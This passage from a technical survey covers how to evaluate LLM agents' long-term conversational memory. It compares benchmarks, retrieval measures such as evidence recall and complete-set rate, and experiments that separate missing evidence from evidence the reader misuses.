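Stronger systems have closed much of the gap between recall and multi-session questions at a million tokens. *HEAMS* (2026), a November comparison of memory systems, reports that HippoRAG, which searches a graph of linked facts, scored 74.3% on recall and 68.6% on multi-session questions. MilaMem, also in the comparison, scored about the same on both, at 65.7% and 67.1%. In *Eywa* (2026), the multi-session score was higher than the recall score, at 87.8 compared with 81.4.

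At 10 million tokens the gap is still wide. *Context as an Environment* (2026), which introduces a system called Scroll, compares it with published results for three others:

| System | Recall | Multi-session |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 56.2 | 26.1 |
| Hindsight | 51.2 | 16.6 |
| Exabase M-1 | 66.3 | 9.6 |
| Scroll | 75.0 | 21.9 |

Twenty questions per category are too few to rank these systems, but all four have a gap of at least 30 points. The paper attributes Scroll's misses to search filters that were too narrow, so it found only some of the items and undercounted. The missing evidence was available to the system, so these are omissions, the usual error on questions that require collecting items.

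Guessing may make the gap look smaller than it is. In *HEAMS*, a model with no access to the conversation correctly answered 12.9% of the multi-session questions at a million tokens but only 1.4% of the recall questions. It is easier to guess that someone considered two banks than that they had $50,000 to invest.

The choice of judge model matters even more. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports that one system passed 69.3% of the million-token questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 84.1% with GPT-6 Sol. A 15-point difference between two papers could therefore come entirely from the judge. Comparing recall and multi-session scores within one paper avoids this problem, unless the judge is more lenient towards one type of answer.

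### Matching the spread to the agent

The right benchmark depends on where an agent's evidence will be. An assistant that has many short chats with one user needs a test that spreads evidence over sessions. If it also helps that user with work, health and money, the test should include questions that combine evidence from those topics. An assistant in a company's chat system has to keep track of speakers and channels. A coding assistant that works on one project for a year mainly has to deal with a long history in which everything is related.

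| Kind of spread | Benchmarks | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | LongMemEval, ConvoMem | The subject, since most distractor sessions are about something else |
| Topics | EngramaBench | The session and the kind of detail a question asks for |
| Speakers and channels | EverMemBench, GroupMemBench | Length, and decisions that people later revise |
| Length | BEAM | The questions, and at 10 million tokens the number of linked timelines |

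Unlike EverMemBench, *GroupMemBench* includes questions whose correct answer can depend on who is asking, which matters for an agent that serves a whole team. "When is my next deadline?" has a different answer for each team member. The benchmark also keeps replies in threads, as many workplace chat systems do. It has 120,000 messages and 182 multi-hop questions, according to *EGCForest* (2026).

The differences listed in the last column of the table make it hard to tell why an agent failed. If an agent does well on EngramaBench and badly on EverMemBench, the cause could be the number of speakers, the much longer history, the revised decisions or all of these. Finding out requires changing one of these factors at a time while keeping the questions and evidence the same.

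*MemStrata* (2026) does this for length by testing one memory system on the same LongMemEval questions with about 50 sessions of history and then with 500. On questions about a fact the user or assistant had stated in a single session, the system got 122 of 126 right with the shorter history and 123 with the longer one. On multi-session questions, its score fell from 117 to 102 out of 133. For this system, at least, a longer history hurt accuracy more when the evidence was scattered.

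A similar test could separate the effect of speakers from the effect of length in EverMemBench. For questions like the Swagger one, with all the evidence in one group chat, a tester could replace the project's other two chats with equally long ones from an unrelated project. Because the length would be the same, any rise in accuracy would come from removing confusion between related groups.

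## Measuring whether all the evidence was retrieved

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show whether the retriever missed some of the evidence or the reader misused it. To check the retriever separately, a tester compares the passages it returned with the evidence set. Several common retrieval measures give full credit for finding one item in that set. One item is enough for a single-hop question, but a multi-hop question needs all of them.

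### Measures that stop at the first hit

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the first evidence item ranks. A question scores 1 if that item is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and MRR is the average score over all questions. Any-hit recall is the share of questions for which the top k results contain at least one evidence item.

Both measures work well for the commute question, because finding its only evidence item means finding all the evidence. The instruments question has four evidence items. Suppose retriever A ranks one of them, the remark about the Korg B1, first and misses the other three. Retriever B ranks a chat about concerts first, followed by all four.

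| Measure, top five passages | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any hit | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence items found | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A scores higher on MRR and the two tie on any-hit recall, but only B retrieves enough for the reader to count four instruments. Wu and colleagues also report NDCG, which counts every retrieved evidence item and gives more weight to those ranked higher. NDCG works better in this case, but a retriever that ranks three of the four remarks in the top three places and misses the fourth still scores 0.83.

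*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in real results. One LongMemEval question is about how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. The user said in one session that they ordered it on 5 February, and in another that they received it on 10 February. A standard search returned the order and other chats about photography, but the passage about the arrival ranked below the cutoff. Any-hit recall counts this as a success, although the answer of five days can't be worked out from the retrieved passages.

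Any-hit recall can rank systems in the wrong order. Li and colleagues tested simplified versions of Mem0 (essentially a BM25 search) and A-Mem (an embedding search) on the same stored turns. They also used judge models to assess whether the retrieved passages together were enough to determine the reference answer.

| LongMemEval-S | Mem0 version | A-Mem version |
|---|---|---|
| At least one evidence turn found | 64.8% | 82.2% |
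| Passages judged sufficient | 48% | 38% |
| Answers judged correct | 72.4% | 68.6% |

The embedding search found some of the evidence far more often, but it less often gave the reader enough of it, and its answers were slightly worse. The sufficiency rates for all seven systems are whole percentages, so they probably come from a sample of the 500 questions and are less precise than the figures in the other rows.

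Papers use the word "recall" for more than one measure. MemPalace, an open-source memory system, became known for a Recall@5 of 96.6% on LongMemEval. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) points out that this is any-hit recall, "the most generous variant", and puts MemPalace's question-answering accuracy at about 67%.

Requiring evidence for every necessary fact, rather than just one relevant item, can cut a retrieval score by more than half. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from diaries, social media posts and messages, where several items may record the same fact. With 20 retrieved items, the best retriever tested found at least one relevant item for 73% of questions, but at least one item for each necessary fact for only 34%.

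### Evidence recall and complete-set rate

Let G_q be the evidence set for question q, and S_q the set of items that the retriever returned. Evidence recall is the share of evidence items found. There are two ways to average it over a set of questions Q:

pooled evidence recall = Σ_q |G_q ∩ S_q| / Σ_q |G_q|

question-averaged evidence recall = (1/|Q|) × Σ_q (|G_q ∩ S_q| / |G_q|)

The complete-set rate counts a question only if the retriever found everything:

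complete-set rate = (number of questions for which G_q ⊆ S_q) / |Q|

Suppose a test has just the commute and instruments questions, and the retriever finds the commute remark and one of the four instruments. Pooled recall is 2/5, or 40%. Question-averaged recall is the mean of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. The complete-set rate is 50%.

Pooling gives more weight to questions with many evidence items, which are usually harder. In the REALTALK study by Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko, recall for multi-hop questions is 40.9% in the first five turns when averaged by question, but 34.9% in the final ten when pooled. Adding five turns can't lower the recall for any question, so the drop must come from the different averaging, which means that questions with larger evidence sets had lower recall.

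Papers use both averages, and they use several names for the complete-set rate. Cao, He and Tan (2026) state in *HiGMem* that they average over questions. The formula in *PERSIST* (2026), a paper on memory for spoken dialogue, also averages over questions.

| Paper | Evidence recall | Complete-set rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko | "ER" (pooled), "Recall@5" (question-averaged) | "PS", for proof set |
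| Li and colleagues | "Evidence Recall" | "Complete Evidence Recall" |
| *PERSIST* | "Recall@k" (question-averaged) | "EM@k" |
| Cao and colleagues | "Recall@K" (question-averaged) | Not among their main measures |

"EM" is easy to misread, since it usually stands for an exact match between an answer and its reference.

For single-hop questions, the two measures are nearly the same. One of the systems that Li and colleagues tested had an evidence recall of 72.0% and a complete-set rate of 71.6% on 109 single-hop LoCoMo questions. On 33 multi-hop questions, its evidence recall was 42.6% and its complete-set rate was 18.2%, so the retriever often found some of the evidence but seldom all of it.

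Both measures depend on how much text the retriever returns, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the number of turns or tokens that went to the reader. *PERSIST* notes that when k is 1, a question with two evidence items can't score above 50% recall, and its evidence set can't be complete. A system can also get high recall by returning nearly everything. MemPalace's developers once reported 100% on LoCoMo with k set to 50, which Dey and Viradecha describe as effectively retrieving the whole conversation. With k set to 10, the figure was 60.3%. Cao and colleagues report that A-Mem found 75% of LoCoMo's evidence in an average of 100 turns, while their own system found 72% in eight.

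The complete-set rate also depends on the quality of the annotations. Behnam and Wang found that 8 of 51 LongMemEval questions with several evidence items have reference answers that don't follow from the marked evidence, so a complete set isn't always enough. An incomplete set can also be enough. In the tests by Li and colleagues, another version of their system had complete sets for 12% of the multi-hop questions, but the judge models rated its passages sufficient for 30%. This may be because unmarked turns repeat a fact or because the annotators marked more than the answer needs.

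### Complete sets when each item has a 90% chance

The earlier formula for independent reasoning steps also applies to retrieval: a retriever that finds each evidence item independently with probability p finds all n with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, evidence recall is 90% for every size of set, but the complete-set rate falls quickly:

| Items in the evidence set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
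| Complete sets | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 53% |

Some LongMemEval questions have evidence in as many as six sessions. To find all six sessions for 90% of the six-session questions, a retriever would have to find each session with a probability of about 98%.

Real retrievers don't find items independently. REALTALK's 108 multi-hop questions have about three evidence turns each, and pooled recall in Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko's study was 34.9%. A retriever that found each turn independently at that rate would find all three for 4% of the questions, or about five, but the actual number was 36.

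Some sets have fewer than three evidence turns, which raises the expected number of complete sets, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if every question had just one evidence turn, a 34.9% chance of finding it would complete only about 38 sets. The retriever must therefore be getting all the evidence for some questions and little or none for others. This is plausible because evidence turns for one question can be close together or use similar words, so a search that finds one tends to find the rest. Mem0's results on ConvoMem, described earlier, also fell less steeply than they would if each piece of evidence were found independently.

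The formula is a useful warning that high recall can hide many incomplete sets, but it can't replace counting them. In this case, using it to estimate the complete-set rate from recall would have given an answer wrong by a factor of about eight.

### Where REALTALK's evidence gets lost

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko recorded which evidence turns were still present after each stage of retrieval. They chose the settings of their baseline on LoCoMo and then kept them fixed for REALTALK, whose multi-hop questions often ask for a judgement about a person. For these questions, the baseline works in three stages:

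1. It searches the turns by BM25 and by embedding. It also splits the question into as many as six parts by fixed rules, and adds the turns just before and after promising ones. It then merges the rankings, giving the embedding ranking 16 times the weight of BM25.
2. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters scores the 60 best turns for relevance to the question. It sees one turn at a time.
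3. The ten turns with the highest scores go to the reader.

The baseline's 60 candidates contained 172 of the 327 evidence turns, and its final ten contained 114. The candidates included all the evidence for 50 questions, but the final ten included all of it for only 36. So the baseline never retrieved all the evidence for 58 questions, and for another 14 it retrieved all the evidence but then discarded some.

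Scoring turns one at a time helps explain the second loss. If five turns describe the same missed shift at work, all five are relevant and can get high scores. They then fill half of the reader's ten places, and a turn about a different kind of irresponsible behaviour may be left out.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on a graph-based memory system, reports a larger loss on HaluMem, another memory benchmark. In 98.3% of cases, all the evidence was within two steps in the memory graph, but all of it reached the top ten in only 6.4%.

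### Searching by requirement and selecting jointly

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko designed a method, EviCover, to reduce both losses. It uses Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, to direct the search and then choose the final turns.

The model first breaks the question into one to four requirements that a conversation turn could visibly meet. For "Does this person behave irresponsibly?", one requirement might be behaviour that affects other people, and another might be an obligation the person didn't fulfil. This gives the retriever something more concrete to look for than the word "irresponsible".

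The system then searches for one requirement at a time, for up to four rounds. After each round, the model checks up to 16 of the retrieved turns and decides which requirements they meet. It can mark a requirement as met only by citing the ID of a retrieved turn, and the program rejects IDs that don't exist. An unmet requirement becomes the next query.

The small scoring model from the baseline then ranks everything found and keeps the best 120 turns. To choose the final ten, EviCover starts with the highest-ranked cited turn for each requirement and fills the remaining places by score. The larger model then goes through the other candidates in batches of eight. It can make up to three swaps in total, each only when the new turn adds something to a requirement and the old one is redundant.

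| System | Stage | Evidence turns (of 327) | Evidence recall | Complete sets (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Best 60 | 172 | 52.6% | 50 |
| Baseline | Final 10 | 114 | 34.9% | 36 |
| EviCover | Everything found | 217 | 66.4% | 63 |
| EviCover | Best 60 | 188 | 57.5% | 55 |
| EviCover | Best 120 | 207 | 63.3% | 60 |
| EviCover's search, highest scores | Final 10 | 116 | 35.5% | 36 |
| EviCover's search, joint selection | Final 10 | 124 | 37.9% | 38 |

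With EviCover, 45 of the 108 questions never had their full evidence set retrieved. Another three lost part of it in scoring, 22 lost part of it in the final selection, and the remaining 38 had all of it in the reader's context. Full retrieval may have been impossible for some of the 45 because 33 evidence turns had no text.

The final selection looks worse when we count evidence turns than when we count complete sets. The search missed 110 turns, scoring removed 10, and the final selection removed 83. Most of this evidence would have fit in the ten places available. A perfect selection from the same 120 candidates would have kept 62.4% of the evidence turns and all 60 complete sets.

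In the sixth row, only the search improves. EviCover's search found more evidence than the baseline's, but picking the ten highest-scoring candidates gained only two evidence turns and no complete sets. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko saw the same pattern when they stored short extracted facts as well as the turns. The number of evidence turns among the 60 candidates rose from 172 to 188, but the number in the final ten rose only from 114 to 115.

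Joint selection did slightly better. The full method raised evidence recall by 3.1 points over the baseline, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.4. Joint selection raised the complete-set rate by 1.9 points over picking the highest-scoring items from the same candidates, but the interval runs from −1.8 to 5.5, so there may be no real gain. The intervals are wide because all the questions come from ten conversations. Repeating the retrieval three times changed recall very little.

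The system made an average of 17 extra calls to Qwen3-32B and used about 24,600 extra tokens per question, and retrieval time rose from 18 to 42 seconds. The final selection used four-fifths of the tokens. The system used about 1.3 million tokens for each additional complete set of evidence that reached the reader.

### Why better recall didn't clearly improve the answers

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko gave the final ten turns from each system to the same reader, gpt-oss-120b, with the same instructions, and a judge model sorted the answers. In another test, they kept EviCover's turns but changed the reader's instructions, allowing one short reason and requiring it to cite evidence.

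| Judge's verdict | Baseline | EviCover | EviCover, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 32 | 36 |
| Partly correct | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Declined to answer, accepted | 31 | 35 | 24 |
| Declined to answer, rejected | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 18 | 18 | 17 |

The success rate rose from 61.1% to 62.0% with EviCover if accepted refusals count as successes, a change well within the margin of error. The number of correct answers fell by three.

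One reason is that little new evidence reached the reader. EviCover delivered ten more evidence turns over 108 questions and completed two more sets. Answers were at least partly correct, or were accepted refusals, for 89.5% of questions with complete sets and 71.4% of the others. Even if completing a set caused that whole difference, two more complete sets would add less than half a good answer on average. The effect could be smaller, since questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer.

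The scoring also hides some of the retriever's failures. The judge saw the retrieved turns, so it could accept a refusal when those turns lacked the answer, even if the answer was elsewhere in the conversation. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko caution that an accepted refusal doesn't prove that a question is unanswerable. With the new instructions, the reader gave four more correct answers, but the success rate fell to 55.6%, mainly because there were fewer accepted refusals. Changing the instructions affected this score more than changing the retriever did.

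Larger improvements in evidence do seem to help. *Recall What Is Missing* also selects passages jointly, but without calls to a language model. Its method, MemPursuit, works on the vectors that the embedding search has already computed:

1. It selects the memory whose vector best matches the question vector, q.
2. It finds the weighted average of the selected vectors that comes closest to q, and subtracts it. What remains is r = q − Σ αᵢmᵢ, where mᵢ are the selected vectors and αᵢ their weights.
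3. It adds the memory whose vector has the largest dot product with r, then repeats the last two steps.

A near-copy of a selected memory usually matches r poorly, because the average already accounts for most of what it would add. One LoCoMo question asks which of Deborah's family and friends have died. A standard search returned several memories about her father and one about someone else's mother. MemPursuit returned memories about Deborah's father, her mother and her friend Karlie.

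With ten memories per question, this method retrieved every evidence session for 84.5% of LoCoMo questions, up from 77.1%. Accuracy rose by 7.2 points overall and by 12.8 points on multi-hop questions. These retrieval rates aren't comparable with REALTALK's, because they count sessions instead of turns and include single-hop questions.

Two other results also link complete retrieval to accuracy. When Li and colleagues let their system keep searching LoCoMo, its complete-set rate rose from 40.5% to 63.0% and its accuracy from 53.5% to 70.0%, although the reader also got 34 turns instead of 10. On LongMemEval-S, Chanhnourack's full retrieval system correctly answered 23 questions that a simpler baseline got wrong. For 18 of those questions, the baseline's passages lacked some of the marked evidence.

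These results suggest that complete evidence matters, but that EviCover's gain in complete sets was too small to improve its answers.

### Age and wording of the missed evidence

In REALTALK, the median evidence turn is 12 days and 380 turns before the end of the conversation, and 72% of evidence turns are at least a week old. The questions have no dates, so Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko measured to the last turn, and the real distances could be longer.

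Recall did not fall steadily with age, however:

| Age of the evidence turn | Baseline evidence recall, final ten |
|---|---|
| 0–2 days | 32.4% |
| 3–6 days | 40.7% |
| 7–13 days | 32.2% |
| 14 days or more | 34.9% |

The most recent evidence was no easier to find than evidence from two weeks earlier, as expected from a retriever that ignores dates.

Wording is a more likely cause of the misses. Of the 294 evidence turns that have text, 63.3% share no content word with their question. If BM25 searches with the original question, it has almost nothing to match in those turns, which may be why the best settings gave it so little weight. Embedding search can still find some of them, so comparing recall for turns with and without shared words would show how much wording matters.

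### Logging what survives each stage

A tester can run the same kind of analysis on any agent that exposes the passages it retrieves.

1. **Choose the unit of evidence.** Use turns if the annotations allow it, since a retrieved summary may lack the evidence, as LoCoMo's often did. If the system stores extracted facts, keep the ID of the turn behind each fact. Set aside questions with no marked evidence, since the complete-set formula counts an empty set as complete.
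2. **Save the IDs after every stage.** For most systems, the stages are everything found, the ranked candidates, and the final passages that the reader gets. Record the number of passages and tokens at each stage too.
3. **Find where each set first became incomplete.** Every question then falls into one of four groups, as in the REALTALK study: never fully found, lost in scoring, lost in the final selection, or complete. If most failures are in the first group, the search needs work. If most are in the third, better searching will do little until the selection improves. Chanhnourack's logs for LongMemEval-S show a system with few losses at either point. The search found all the evidence sessions for 468 of 470 answerable questions, and the final selection of up to 16 sessions kept them all for 462.
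4. **Report both measures by size of evidence set.** Give evidence recall and complete-set rate separately for questions with one, two, three, and four or more evidence items, with the number of questions in each group. Among questions with the same number of items, pooled and question-averaged recall are equal, so most of the confusion over averaging disappears. The breakdown also prevents a large number of one-item questions from hiding failures on the rest.
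5. **Allow for shared histories.** When many questions use the same conversation, calculate the margin of error by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions. With only ten conversations, a difference of two or three complete sets is too small to show that one retriever is better.

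## Telling missing evidence from misused evidence

Retrieval logs show whether the reader had all the marked evidence, but not whether it would have answered correctly with all of it, or why it sometimes answers incorrectly even then. To find out, a tester can run the same questions under three conditions and compare the scores.

### The three conditions

1. With own retrieval, the reader gets whatever the memory system returns, as in normal use.
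2. With the full history, the reader gets every session. No evidence is missing, provided the history fits in the model's window.
3. With evidence only, the reader gets just the annotated evidence, in date order.

The reader, its instructions and the judge have to stay the same across the conditions being compared. In EverMemBench, for example, the full-history and memory-system scores are hard to compare because the prompts were different.

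| Comparison | What it mainly shows | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only and a perfect score | Errors the reader makes with nothing missing | Poor reasoning, faulty reference answers and judging errors |
| Full history and evidence only | Harm done by the surrounding text | Distraction, length and the position of the evidence |
| Own retrieval and evidence only | Everything the memory system costs | Missing evidence, distracting passages and details lost in storage |
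| Own retrieval and full history | Whether searching beats reading everything | Gains from a shorter input and losses from missing evidence, which can cancel out |

In the second comparison, removing the other sessions takes away distractions, but it also shortens the input and brings the evidence closer together, so it is easy to read too much into the result. A tester can separate these effects by first adding back unrelated sessions, then replacing them with similar ones of the same length. Any further drop in the score after the swap comes from similarity, since the length hasn't changed.

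The evidence-only condition can also give away part of the answer. For the instruments question, the reader gets four sessions, each mentioning one instrument, so it could answer "four" just by counting sessions. It also doesn't have to decide whether a rented violin in another session counts. Evidence-only scores therefore tend to overstate how well the reader handles collecting questions.

It helps to compare individual questions as well as averages. If the reader answers incorrectly when given only the evidence, the cause is probably the reader or a faulty annotation. If it answers correctly then but incorrectly with its own retrieval, the logs can show whether it retrieved all the evidence. An incomplete set suggests that missing evidence caused the error, while a complete one points to distracting passages. Some answers will change between runs by chance, so it is worth repeating each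 condition before explaining any single question.

### LongMemEval's results from 2024

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on LongMemEval-S. It scored 87.0% with only the evidence sessions and 60.6% with the full history of about 115,000 tokens. They describe this 26.4-point difference as a 30% drop, which is relative to the evidence-only score.

They also tried Chain-of-Note, a method in which the reader writes down the relevant information from each session before answering.

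| Reader | Evidence only | Full history | Evidence only, with notes | Full history, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 33.4% | 84.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 45.4% | 71.0% | 42.0% |

Notes helped GPT-4o in both conditions. They raised Llama 70B's score by 10 points when it had only the evidence, but lowered it by 5 when it had the full history. Llama 70B also did better than the smaller Llama when both had only the evidence, but worse when both had the full history. A reader or instructions chosen from evidence-only scores could therefore be a poor choice for long inputs.

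The layout of the evidence mattered too. In a comparison of formats, GPT-4o was given only the evidence sessions, in JSON, a structured data format. It scored 82.2% when it answered directly and 92.4% when it took notes first. The evidence was complete both times, so the 10-point difference comes from how the model used it.

To test models with the system's own retrieval, Wu and colleagues used the longer LongMemEval-M and their best memory design. The top ten passages contained all the evidence for 77.2% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 13.2% of all questions wrongly despite having complete evidence, and these were nearly half of its errors. Llama 8B did so on 24.6%. The paper's text gives a range of 15% to 19% for this error, but in its chart those figures appear to belong to wrong answers with incomplete evidence. GPT-4o also answered 8.0% of the questions correctly with incomplete evidence.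 In most of these cases, a fact had been updated and the retriever had found the new value but not the old one.

The 2024 test of commercial assistants illustrates a storage problem. GPT-4o got 91.8% of the questions right when it read the whole history, but ChatGPT, running on the same model with its own memory, got 57.7%. Coze with GPT-4o got 33.0%. The histories were short, so length can't explain much of the loss. Accuracy fell most on questions with scattered evidence. Coze with GPT-4o correctly answered 13 of 16 questions about one session but 5 of 34 that combined several, mainly because it hadn't recorded the facts needed.

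### Newer readers with the full history

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues), a November 2026 paper, repeats the comparison with newer models. Its evidence-only condition keeps every session that contains marked evidence and drops the rest, so some irrelevant turns remain.

| Benchmark and reader | Question type | Full history | Evidence sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Qwen3.5-27B | Single-hop | 92.2% | 93.2% |
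| LoCoMo, Qwen3.5-27B | Multi-hop | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | Single-hop | 89.8% | 94.9% |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | Multi-hop | 80.1% | 85.5% |
| LongMemEval-S, Qwen3.5-27B | Single-session-user | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| LongMemEval-S, Qwen3.5-27B | Multi-session | 75.2% | 88.7% |

Across all LongMemEval-S questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.6% when given only the evidence sessions and 83.2% when given the full history. This 9.4-point gap is about a third of GPT-4o's in 2024, although the two evaluations used different judges and instructions.

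The gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores appears to have different causes on the two benchmarks. On LongMemEval-S, removing the other sessions cut the gap from 19 points to 8, so more than half of it came from the surrounding text. On LoCoMo, the gap was still between 9 and 10 points with only the evidence sessions, and for GPT-4.1-mini it hardly changed. Better retrieval alone is unlikely to close the LoCoMo gap, since humans had a similar one.

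LoCoMo's histories are also about a fifth as long as LongMemEval-S's, so they contain less distracting text. Even so, removing that text raised Qwen's score on temporal questions from 66.4% to 83.8%.

### Giving the reader the complete memory store

If a memory system rewrites conversations as short facts, a low score with own retrieval could mean that the search missed a fact or that the system never stored it. Huang and colleagues separated these cases by giving the reader everything in the store, with no search. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on LoCoMo:

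| What the system stores | Single-hop: own retrieval | Single-hop: complete store | Multi-hop: own retrieval | Multi-hop: complete store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw conversation | 68.7% | 92.2% | 55.0% | 78.7% |
| Mem0's facts | 66.0% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| EMem's event records | 82.4% | 84.9% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Memora's memories | 90.4% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 80.1% |

A plain search over the raw conversation lost more than 20 points on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. Retrieval caused the whole loss, since nothing had been rewritten. Mem0's problem was mainly the content of its store. Reading all of it helped only a little and left the single-hop score 22 points below that of the raw conversation. EMem's weakness on multi-hop questions came mostly from search, because reading its whole store recovered 8.6 of the 10.3 points it lacked.

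This test still can't show whether a detail is missing from the store or present in a form the reader can't use. For instance, a store might contain both "Melanie ran a charity race" and "Melanie was nervous" without recording that the race made her nervous.

On LongMemEval-S, the same rewriting can help with scattered evidence and hurt elsewhere. With Mem0's complete store, the reader answered only 14.3% of questions about what the assistant had said, compared with 98.2% from the full history. On multi-session questions, it answered 79.7% with the store and 75.2% with the full history. The store had about 6,700 tokens instead of 104,000, so the reader had far less to sort through.

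As a related control in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues used the annotations to help select passages from each system's complete store. This improved all seven systems tested, but every store still scored at least 7.6 points below the original evidence sessions, even without a length limit.

A tester can also keep the memories fixed and change the model that answers from them. ContextFact's system scored 86.5% on LoCoMo when Qwen3.5-27B answered from memories it had built itself, and 93.6% when Claude Opus 5.5 answered from the same memories. Qwen must therefore have had enough information to answer many of the questions it got wrong.

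### Combining facts when nothing is missing

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests harder ways of combining evidence. It has 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens each, covering either someone's personal life or a software project. The names are invented, so a reader can't answer from general knowledge.

In one history, a user with tendinitis mentions two plans. If the user's health condition changes, their exercise routine will change to yoga twice a week. If the exercise routine changes, the user will work out at Crysthene Pool. Later, the user reports that the tendinitis has cleared up. No turn states where the user now exercises, but the answer follows from the three remarks. Jung and colleagues call this a cascade, because one change alters other facts.

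In formal terms, each dependent fact v may have a rule φ that gives its new value when the fact it depends on, u, changes to u*. The new value is

v* = φ(u*) if the history states a rule, and "uncertain" if it doesn't.

For a longer chain, the reader applies the rules one after another, inferring the new routine from the change in health and then the new place from the new routine.

When the history has no rule, the benchmark calls the task "absence". In one software project, the team moves from one hosting service to another. The deployment command depended on the old service, and nobody says what the new command is. The correct response is that the command is now uncertain, even though the old one is still in the history.

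Bao and colleagues ran MEME under all three conditions. For own retrieval, the table shows results from their plain embedding search over the raw conversation, with reranking. The reader is DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Task | What the reader must do | Own retrieval | Full history | All the evidence, nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Repeat one fact word for word | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Aggregation | Combine three facts from separate sessions | 21% | 59% | 63% |
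| Tracking | List a fact's successive values in order | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| Deletion | Stop reporting a fact the user has withdrawn | 29% | 63% | 86% |
| Cascade | Work out a value from a rule and a change | 4% | 48% | 82% |
| Absence | Recognise that an old value no longer holds | 18% | 24% | 92% |

For example, aggregation scores rose 38 points when the agent was given the full history instead of relying on its own retrieval, so the search was missing evidence. Removing the surrounding text added only 4 more points, so distraction was a small problem. The remaining 37% of answers were wrong even though the agent had all the evidence.

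That last figure is surprisingly high, since independent errors of 1% per fact would make only about 3% of the answers wrong. The reader's errors therefore seem to come from selecting the facts the question needs or combining them, rather than from reading any one fact. The other two readers, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B, did no better. With all the evidence, they scored 98% and 97% on exact recall but only 47% and 56% on aggregation.

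The readers' scores differed more on cascades. When given all the evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82%, Qwen3.5-35B 40% and the older GPT-4o-mini only 2%. Using GPT-4o-mini to compare retrievers on cascades would be pointless, because even a perfect retriever could hardly change its score.

The 68-point jump on absence questions is harder to explain. Jung and colleagues removed all the unrelated sessions from the histories of three memory systems, and the absence scores stayed low, so unrelated text alone probably doesn't explain the jump. Differences in the readers' instructions may have contributed, or the full history may have contained other remarks that made the old value look current.

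### Separating causes when a system fails

MEME's cascades also show why a retriever can return one part of the evidence and miss another. A question about where the user exercises resembles the rule that mentions the pool, but not the remark about tendinitis. Jung and colleagues examined cascade failures for BM25 and embedding search, counting only cases in which the system had gotten the original value right. The retrieved passages always included the rule. With 20 passages, the change was missing in 12 of 22 failures. In the other 10, the reader model received both the rule and the change but still answered incorrectly.

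Rewriting the reader's instructions is a quick way to check whether evidence is missing or misused. Jung and colleagues told the reader to find the rule, check whether the fact it depends on had changed, and then answer. With embedding search, the cascade score rose from near zero to 34%. With two systems that had failed to retrieve the change, it stayed at or near zero. The new instructions are useful for diagnosis but not as a general fix, because they tell the reader how to solve the problem being tested. When applied to every question, they cut exact recall with embedding search from 95% to 55%.

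A missing fact can also produce a correct answer by accident. When embedding search finds nothing useful, the reader answers that it doesn't know, which matches the reference answer "uncertain" on an absence question. Counting these matches would have raised the score to 63% in the longest histories, which have 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Jung and colleagues give credit only if the system also answered correctly before the change, which keeps the score between 10% and 14%.

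Bao and colleagues summarise the diagnosis with two rates. Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved passages contain enough evidence, and utilization is the reader's accuracy on those questions. On MEME, their plain search had 76% coverage and 74% utilization, while a system called MemU had 36% and 84%. MemU's utilization may be higher because the questions it covered were easier, rather than because its passages are easier to use, since it covered fewer than half as many questions. A fair comparison of utilization would use only questions that both systems covered.

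### Whether the drop persists

Some models released in 2026 still score much lower when given full histories. Jung and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the facts it needed and with a whole 35,000-token history. With the full history, its aggregation score fell from 87% to 21%, its cascade score from 84% to 5%, and its exact recall from 100% to 50%. Length can't be the only reason, because the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's exact recall stayed at 100%. Bare facts are also easier to read than the conversations they come from.

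In the October 2026 tests by Bao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost much less on aggregation but 34 points on cascades. Qwen3.5-27B lost 13.5 points on LongMemEval's multi-session questions but only about 3 on facts the user had stated in a single session. The drop therefore persists in these models, and its size depends heavily on what the reader has to do with the evidence. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026, which may lose less.

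### Evidence that stays stored but becomes harder to use

In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as an agent's memory fills up. They kept the evidence for each LongMemEval question in the store and added up to 400 irrelevant sessions, which increased the average history from about 4,200 tokens to just over a million. An answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had called the memory system no more than twice.

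| Memory system | Agent model | No added sessions | 400 added sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% |
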